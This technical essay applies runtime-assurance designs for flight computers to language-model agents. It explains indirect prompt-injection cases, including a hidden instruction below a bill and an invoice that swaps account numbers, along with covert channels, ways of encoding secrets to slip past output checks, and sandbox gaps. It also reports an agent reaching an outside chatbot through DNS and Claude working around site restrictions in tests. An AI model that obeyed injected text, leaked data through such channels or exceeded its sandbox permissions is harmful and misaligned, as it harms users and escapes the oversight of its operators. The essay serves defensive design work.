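The rules are also hard to write. The paper's sample formula for the pitch limit multiplies three settings, and one of them is zero by default, so the formula, read literally, would reject any limit above zero. The formula is only an illustration, but a mistake like this in a real checker would block legitimate commands.

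The table gives the average delay in delivering a message to two widely used flight control programs, ArduPilot and PX4:

| Configuration | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.4 ms | 1.0 ms |
| With the network software isolated | 3.8 ms | 6.7 ms |
| With isolation and command checks | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms |

The checks added only about 0.25 ms of delay and 14 MB of memory use. Isolation delayed PX4 much more, mainly because the two virtual machines repeatedly poll a shared buffer for messages. The researchers expect to reduce this delay with changes to Linux. All these results come from a simulator, so they are weak evidence about timing on a real drone.

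### Response times on the flight computer

On the single-core schedule, the Monitor runs every 20 ms and Control runs immediately afterward. Control therefore acts on a proposal at most 20 ms after the Planner writes it. For example, if the Planner writes a proposal at 26 ms, the start of its second slot, the Monitor starts checking it at 40 ms and Control acts on it by 46 ms.

Now suppose the Planner falls silent after that message. The designers have set messages to expire after 80 ms, so this one expires at 106 ms. The Monitor can detect this only when it runs:

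| Monitor slot starts | Age of the last message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 14 ms | Valid |
| 60 ms | 34 ms | Valid |
| 80 ms | 54 ms | Valid |
| 100 ms | 74 ms | Valid |
| 120 ms | 94 ms | Expired |

Control runs from 122 to 126 ms, so the fallback controller acts by 126 ms, within 100 ms of the last message. At an illustrative speed of 100 m/s, the aircraft flies 10 m in 100 ms.

A shorter expiry time would speed up the response but cause needless takeovers. If the Planner repeats its 24 ms inference without a break, it finishes at 68, 116, 188 and 236 ms, so the gaps between proposals are 48 or 72 ms. With a 60 ms expiry time, the proposal from 116 ms would have expired when the Monitor ran at 180 ms, even though the Planner was working normally. An 80 ms limit avoids this, but one difficult 33 ms inference could still cause a takeover. If it began at 116 ms, it would end at 215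 ms, and the previous proposal would be 84 ms old when the Monitor ran at 200 ms.

In every slot, the Monitor should check the path Control is following against the aircraft's current state, even if no message has expired. It also has to look ahead, which the pendulum's monitor didn't do. If the Monitor approves a path at 40 ms, it can't reject that path until 60 ms, and Control may need until 66 ms to respond. The Monitor should therefore approve a path only if the fallback controller could still recover the aircraft at 66 ms.

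An expiry time lets the Monitor detect a Planner that has stopped sending, but not one that keeps sending the same outdated path. The Monitor can't rely on the Planner's time stamps, because an untrusted program could put a new time on an old message. The Monitor should record for itself when each message arrives and check the path as if it were new.

ASTM requires designers to account for these delays and everything else from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. A climb away from terrain takes seconds, so the manoeuvre will usually need a much larger margin than the computer's 100 ms delay.

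### Harmful proposals inside the limits

A monitor enforces only the limits its designers wrote. If it checked only terrain clearance and how sharply the aircraft turned, the Planner could steer away from every airport until the fuel ran low, and each proposal would still pass.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this kind of failure by injecting random faults into a vehicle's high-level commands. Safety checks on the vehicle's movement weren't enough to ensure that it carried out its mission correctly. A later test with lane and speed commands from a trained neural network supported the same conclusion. The paper proposes checking each command against the mission before the vehicle carries it out.

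The flight computer's designers can do the same by making the Monitor reject any path that leaves too little fuel to reach an airport. They can find further rules by going through the aircraft's safety assessment and asking how a valid-looking path could cause each hazard. This won't catch a hazard that nobody thought of, and the specification of a verified geofence in the HACMS programme failed in a similar way. Simplex also doesn't ensure good decisions, since a Planner can waste fuel within the permitted reserve without making the aircraft unsafe.

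### Sensors shared with the network

If Control sends the same wrong altitude to the Planner and the Monitor, the Planner may propose a path that is too low and the Monitor may approve it. The fallback controller could make the same mistake. The rover has this weakness because its network, monitor and fallback controller all use the same LiDAR distances.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) discuss the effects of LiDAR errors in the journal version of their paper, *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. A false reading close to the rover causes an unnecessary stop, which is safe. A reading that makes an obstacle seem farther away could cause a crash, but they expect this only if the sensor is faulty or someone is deceiving it. Neither happened in their tests, but they still recommend a separate check for sensor faults.

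An attacker is harder to deal with than a random fault. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns mobile phone networks, notes that earlier work calculated the risk from an imperfect monitor using its rates of missed problems and false alarms. Those rates mean little if an attacker chooses the false readings. The paper therefore examines whether a monitor with corrupted measurements can still determine when to switch.

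ASTM's input manager compares independent measurements with each other and with known physical behaviour. On the flight computer, the Monitor could compare altitude readings from air pressure, satellite navigation and radar. If the pressure altitude jumps by 300 m in one frame while the other two stay steady, the Monitor can discard it. Comparing sensors helps only if they don't fail together. It is worth adding wiring to give the Monitor at least one source that the Planner can't influence and doesn't depend on.

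### Needless takeovers

A cautious monitor will sometimes reject a good proposal. The flight computer's Monitor runs 50 times a second, so even one false alarm per million checks would cause a takeover about every five and a half hours of flight. Crews may stop trusting a system that often interrupts them, and a takeover at a bad moment can itself be dangerous. The drone paper gives the example of a skilled operator who deliberately opens the parachute outside the permitted conditions to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash, a command the checker would block.

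Looser limits reduce false alarms but leave less room for recovery. The researchers kept the rover's side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have stopped the rover too often. They considered this acceptable because the network normally drives at no more than 1 m/s. An assessor couldn't accept that argument for an untrusted Planner, because it relies on the network behaving normally.

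ASTM asks designers to state an acceptable false alarm rate and set the threshold to meet it. Predicting the aircraft's path more accurately can also reduce false alarms, because the Monitor can then safely allow proposals closer to the limit. If no threshold gives both enough recovery room and few enough false alarms, the designers should restrict where the Planner may operate.

### Rapid switching

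If the fallback controller takes over at a limit, brings the aircraft just inside it and returns control to a faulty Planner, the Planner can cross the limit again and the two can keep alternating. Engineers call this chattering. Switching badly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable alone.

The pendulum's two thresholds prevent this because the network regains control only after the index has fallen from 1 to below 0.1. The rover waits for a person after an emergency stop. The flight computer's designers could require the Planner to produce a series of acceptable proposals before it regains control, and could keep it off for the rest of the flight after several takeovers. A malicious Planner could then take itself out of service, but it could do that anyway by sending nothing.

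Switching even once between controllers can also jolt the aircraft if their commands are very different. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts. In the original Simplex design, new software first ran with its output monitored but unused, and took control only after that output had settled. The fallback controller can likewise run in every Control slot, even while the aircraft is following the Planner, so that it starts from the aircraft's actual state when it takes over.

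Designers can also correct each command instead of replacing the controller. A control barrier function is a mathematical condition that keeps a system inside a safe region, and software can use it to change an unsafe command as little as possible. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes putting control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a research jet. Correcting commands avoids abrupt switches between controllers, but designers still need an accurate model of the aircraft and a plan for when the Planner stops sending commands.

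### No safe state to return to

Unlike the rover, an aeroplane can't stop, so its fallback controller has to keep it flying, possibly in bad weather or with a failed engine. Even a perfect takeover can't save the aircraft if the Planner has already led it into a narrow valley that it can't climb out of.

The Monitor can prevent this by rejecting any path that passes through a point from which the fallback controller couldn't escape. In mountains, it would have to check that the aircraft could climb or turn clear of the terrain from every point on the proposed path. This takes more calculation than checking the path alone, and the Monitor has only 2 ms per slot. The designers could calculate safe escape routes before the flight or have the Planner submit one with each proposal. The Monitor would then only need to verify the route, much as Sha's checker verifies that a list is in order. If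 the Planner submitted a bad escape route, the Monitor would reject the proposal.

Several fallback controllers can cover more situations than one. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a machine-learning autopilot for light aircraft that is backed up first by an automatic recovery function and then by the pilot, who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The pilot is an effective backup only if there is time to understand the situation. For an unmanned cargo aircraft, they describe a system that, as a last resort, ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, before it can reach a populated one. No airliner could use this option.

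There will still be some conditions that no fallback controller can handle. F3269 requires designers to keep the system out of these conditions, so the flight computer should disconnect the Planner before the aircraft enters them, while the fallback controller can still take over safely.

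## Using the same design for language-model agents

The Monitor can check a flight path because a path is a set of numbers and engineers know most of the rules for a safe one. A language-model agent is harder to check. It is a program in which a language model carries out a task by reading documents and calling tools such as email, file storage or a bank's payment service.

A language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from other text it reads. An attacker can therefore put instructions in an email or web page and wait for an agent to read them, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. If the model follows those instructions, it misuses tools it has permission to use.

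Most language-model agents have little protection against untrusted components. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared deployed agents with operating systems and found that whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. Each tool checks access separately, so if the file tool refuses to write a file, the model can write it from the command line instead. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation between tools in the agents it studied, because all tool results go into the same model context. *SideKernel* (2026) reports anecdotally that most people who use coding agents don't run them in a sandbox (an isolated environment).

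### An agent drawn as partitions

The policy architecture for an agent that pays invoices might look like this, with capitals for the trusted components:

```
   User ------ task ------> Model <------ invoices ------ Mailbox
                              |
                              | payment requests
                              v
   SUPPLIER LIST -----> PAYMENT GUARD
                              |
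                              | approved payments
                              v
                         CREDENTIALS ---------> Bank
```

The model runs in an untrusted partition with no channel to the network. Only the Credentials partition holds the key to the bank account and can connect to the bank, so the model can't leak the key and can make payments only through the guard. The Mailbox copies invoices to the model and accepts no data from it. Any other tool that takes requests from the model would need its own guard.

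If the model runs on its provider's computers, the agent's software needs a connection to them, and the designers must make sure the connection leads nowhere else. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, treat this connection as internal to the agent and assume that the provider doesn't help the attacker.

Language-model agents mostly don't need the ARINC 653 schedule, because tasks such as paying an invoice don't have to finish within 20 ms. A simple limit on the agent's running time can replace it.

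### What the payment guard can check

AgentDojo, a common set of test tasks for agents, includes a similar task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill of 98.70 that is in a text file. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reproduces a version of the task that contains an attack. The attacker wants to learn which music streaming service the user has, so text below the bill, supposedly from the user, tells the model to first send 0.01 to a different account and name the service in the payment's subject line.

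In the partitioned agent, the model can send the guard only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. The limits here are illustrative:

| Item | What the guard does |
|---|---|
| Payee | Requires a supplier on the list, and takes the account number from the list |
| Amount | Allows up to 500 per payment and 1,000 per day |
| Invoice number | Rejects a number that the agent has already paid |
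| Subject line | Writes it without using any text from the model |

The AgentDojo attack fails because the attacker's account isn't on the supplier list and the model can't write a subject line. But a misled model can still overpay a listed supplier, or pay it twice by inventing a second invoice number. A dishonest supplier could gain up to 1,000 a day this way until somebody noticed. The model can also leave bills unpaid.

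The payment amount is also a small covert channel. It can take 50,000 values, from 0.01 to 500.00, so each payment can carry log₂(50,000), or about 15.6 bits, to the supplier. That is enough for a four-digit PIN, if the model has read one. The guard could close most of this channel by requiring the amount to match a purchase order, but then the agent couldn't pay bills without one, such as the electricity bill.

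New suppliers are harder to check because their account number may appear only on the invoice, leaving the guard nothing to compare it with. *A2AS* (2025) describes an invoice with hidden text that makes an AI assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. A person should therefore confirm the number by another route, such as calling the supplier on a known phone number. The person should see the guard's own record of the request, because a misled model could write a misleading summary. The approval should go straight to the guard.

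### Agents in small virtual machines

Hosted agent services already provide the model's partition. *Tide* (2026) reports that these services run each agent in its own small virtual machine, with its own operating system kernel. This separates customers from each other, but it doesn't stop a misled agent from misusing the files and connections it has been given.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) adds the guards and the separate credentials. The virtual machine has no network card, and trusted software on the host decides whether to allow each outgoing connection and each file change the user takes back from the agent. The agent sees only a placeholder for each key, and the host inserts the real key into requests to the sites that key is for.

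Without a network card, the agent also can't use DNS, the system that translates site names into addresses. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS. The network filter didn't cover DNS, so the sandbox had a communication path that its designers hadn't planned.

Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, including one where the host blocked a key from being sent in the wrong part of a request. The checks test only the boundary and don't measure how well agents work inside it. The first version doesn't use the extra confinement available for its virtual machine software.

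Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, also puts an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine and checks the file changes and network requests that leave it. Its monitor can release an action, refuse it or hold it while the agent continues. For example, a setup guide might tell a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the user saves a version of the code, as many legitimate guides do. Kairos holds the change in a temporary copy of the files and discards it if the script then tries to send out a private key.

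The monitor releases an action automatically if the values that direct it, such as a payment's recipient, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. A second language model decides the doubtful cases, but it can't override a rule that forbids an action. Checking adds about 1.9 ms to each file operation and 1.2 ms to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time the model takes.

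Neither system uses a formally verified separation kernel. Both depend on virtual machine software and a Linux host, which are much larger than seL4. No talk at the 2026 seL4 summit describes running a language-model agent on the kernel, although one describes using agents to develop seL4 systems. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes a minimal trusted kernel for agents, similar to seL4.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates the parts of the agent that choose actions from the parts that read documents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that it uses two models. The privileged model sees the user's request but no documents, and writes a program for the whole task. The quarantined model reads the documents but can't call tools. For the AgentDojo bill, the program might be:

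```
text    = read_file("bill-december-2023.txt")
details = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", text)
send_money(details.account, details.amount)
```

The text in the bill can't add a second payment because the program was complete before either model read the bill. It could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's account number. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and checks the labels before every tool call. A policy could block any payment to an account number that came from a document.

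Hempel and colleagues compared CaMeL with Kairos on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 as the agent's model and no human approvals:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos, refusing every doubtful action | No measurable difference from full Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
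| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Kairos has the better balance in these tests, but CaMeL would be the better choice where a single successful attack could do great harm. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so the researchers connected Kairos to them through an adapter instead of running the agent in Kairos's virtual machine. The results therefore measure how well Kairos chooses which actions to allow, but not how well the virtual machine isolates the agent.

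*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 82.7% to 38.0%. Part of the drop may come from strict policies with nobody available to approve exceptions. But Peters-Gill and colleagues turned the policies off and found that CaMeL still lowered the success rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks for teams of agents. The rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better models seem to reduce the loss. CaMeL also uses nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary agent.

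Connecting several CaMeL agents can undo the protection CaMeL provides. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction hidden in the database passed through the database agent and the coordinator as data. The coordinator then included it in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

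Their remedy gives each pair of agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction channel. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, this cut the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero, compared with 12.9% for unprotected agents. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so stronger attacks might give different results.

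Proofs are starting to appear for this kind of design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes software for running agents, with information-flow guarantees backed by a machine-checked proof in Lean. As with seL4, such a proof can show where information may go but not whether a permitted payment is sensible.

### Tasks and tools that change

An aircraft's configuration stays fixed throughout a flight, and assessors can spend months on it. An agent may get a new task every few minutes and a new tool every week, and nobody can assess each combination that carefully.

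Designers can instead fix the configuration for one task at a time. CaMeL does this with its program, and Tracekit Box starts a new virtual machine for each job. This works for paying a bill but not for a task whose next step depends on what the agent finds. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, because it fixes its program in advance. Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls with a policy based on the task, completed only 6.7% of those tasks when not under attack. Kairos completed 51.7% when not under attack and 37.1% under attack, compared with 53.3% and 55.5% for an unprotected agent.

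Separation kernels are also becoming more flexible. At the seL4 summit, researchers presented Carrels, a prototype that creates, moves and removes isolated containers while the system runs. But each change can introduce a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case of a model breaking through the boundary in recent evaluations that used the company's sandbox tooling, but it says models have used configuration mistakes. Automatically comparing each new configuration with a short list of forbidden connections would catch some of these mistakes without a full assessment.

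### Free text

The payment guard is simple because its input is an amount and two identifiers. If the agent writes to customers, a guard can check the recipient, the length and the attachments, but no short program can decide whether a paragraph makes a false promise or contains a disguised secret.

Narrower channels help where the task allows them. In *SPA* (2026), the model that reads untrusted text has no tools and must answer in a format fixed in advance. An agent that sorts customer emails could be limited to choosing one of five departments, a choice that carries at most 2.3 bits per email. An attacker could still cause the agent to send an email to the wrong department, but couldn't make it write anything.

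When the output has to be prose, a second language model can review it, but the same text may mislead both models. Attackers who repeatedly rewrote their text to get past Kairos succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% against an unprotected agent. The attacks that still worked involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the reviewing model treated the attacker's instructions as the user's. "Pay this bill" is close to such a task, which is a good reason to take account numbers from a supplier list rather than from the bill.

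Kairos also searches outgoing data for sensitive values that the agent has read, but a model could get past this check by encoding them. Hempel and colleagues exclude deliberate disguise from their claims about which actions Kairos allows. For an agent that handles valuable secrets, keeping the secrets out of the model's partition is safer than searching for them in outgoing data.

### Shared accelerators

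The flight computer's designers can give the Planner its own accelerator, but a model provider typically serves many customers on shared accelerators. The agent's virtual machine can't separate work that runs on the provider's hardware.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the user's device instead of a provider's servers. It puts the agent's software, the model and outside applications in separate virtual machines connected by explicit channels. The processor protects each machine's memory even from the main operating system. That memory includes the model's cache of text it has already processed, from which an attacker might reconstruct private instructions. The design added less than 5.15% to running time compared with ordinary processes. The test used a prototype board because no commercial hardware supported the design yet. The design doesn't address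 leaks through shared processor components.

For the invoice agent, sharing an accelerator is mainly a privacy risk. Another customer's program might learn what the invoices contain, but if it corrupted the model's output, the guard would still enforce the payee and the limits. A company with very sensitive documents could pay for dedicated hardware.

### Tasks without a fallback controller

If the Monitor rejects the Planner, Control can still fly the aircraft. But no simpler program can take over from a language-model agent that is writing a legal brief or repairing software.

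An agent can often stop, which an aeroplane can't do. A rejected invoice waits for a person, and the worst result is usually a late payment. Stopping is less safe partway through a set of changes, such as when the agent has renamed a file but not updated the references to it. For changes on the agent's own machine, designers can use rollback instead of a fallback controller. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes one sandbox that saves and restores an agent's state within a few milliseconds, and another that undid every change it was supposed to in its developers' tests.

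A sandbox can't undo an email or a bank transfer once it has been sent. Kairos therefore holds such actions until it has decided whether to allow them, and gives the agent a stand-in reply so that it can continue. This doesn't work if the agent needs the real reply, and the agent's later steps may depend on something that never happened. On the open-ended tasks, agents that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usual success rate, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62%. If an agent has to act quickly and can't undo its actions, as when it controls machinery, it needs a real fallback controller.

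### Broad permissions

The Planner needs only one outgoing channel, but a coding agent may need a command line, a code repository and much of the internet, and each permission makes it more useful and more dangerous. Even a list of approved sites leaves the agent a lot of freedom. Tracekit Box restricts which sites an agent may contact but not what it sends them, so an approved site that fetches pages on request could pass the agent's data to an unapproved one.

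In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which removed that connection instead of adding a guard to it.

Removing the connection is the stronger measure when a task doesn't need it, but many useful tasks do. For those tasks, designers can divide a permission into smaller ones. *Sandlock* (2026) recommends controlling the type of web request and the part of the site it goes to, so that an agent could read pages without submitting forms. The agent could still leak some data in the addresses of the pages it requests.

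Human approval can cover the exceptions. In Tracekit Box, a connection to an unlisted site waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. Each agent can make up to 30 such requests a minute, which would leave the person two seconds for each. That is too little time for a careful decision, so the guard has to handle most cases itself. In Kairos's tests without attacks, fixed rules released 83% of actions, but a busy agent could still produce more doubtful cases than a person can review. The invoice agent should ask for approval when a supplier is new or its account number has changed, and pay routine bills within the guard's limits without asking.
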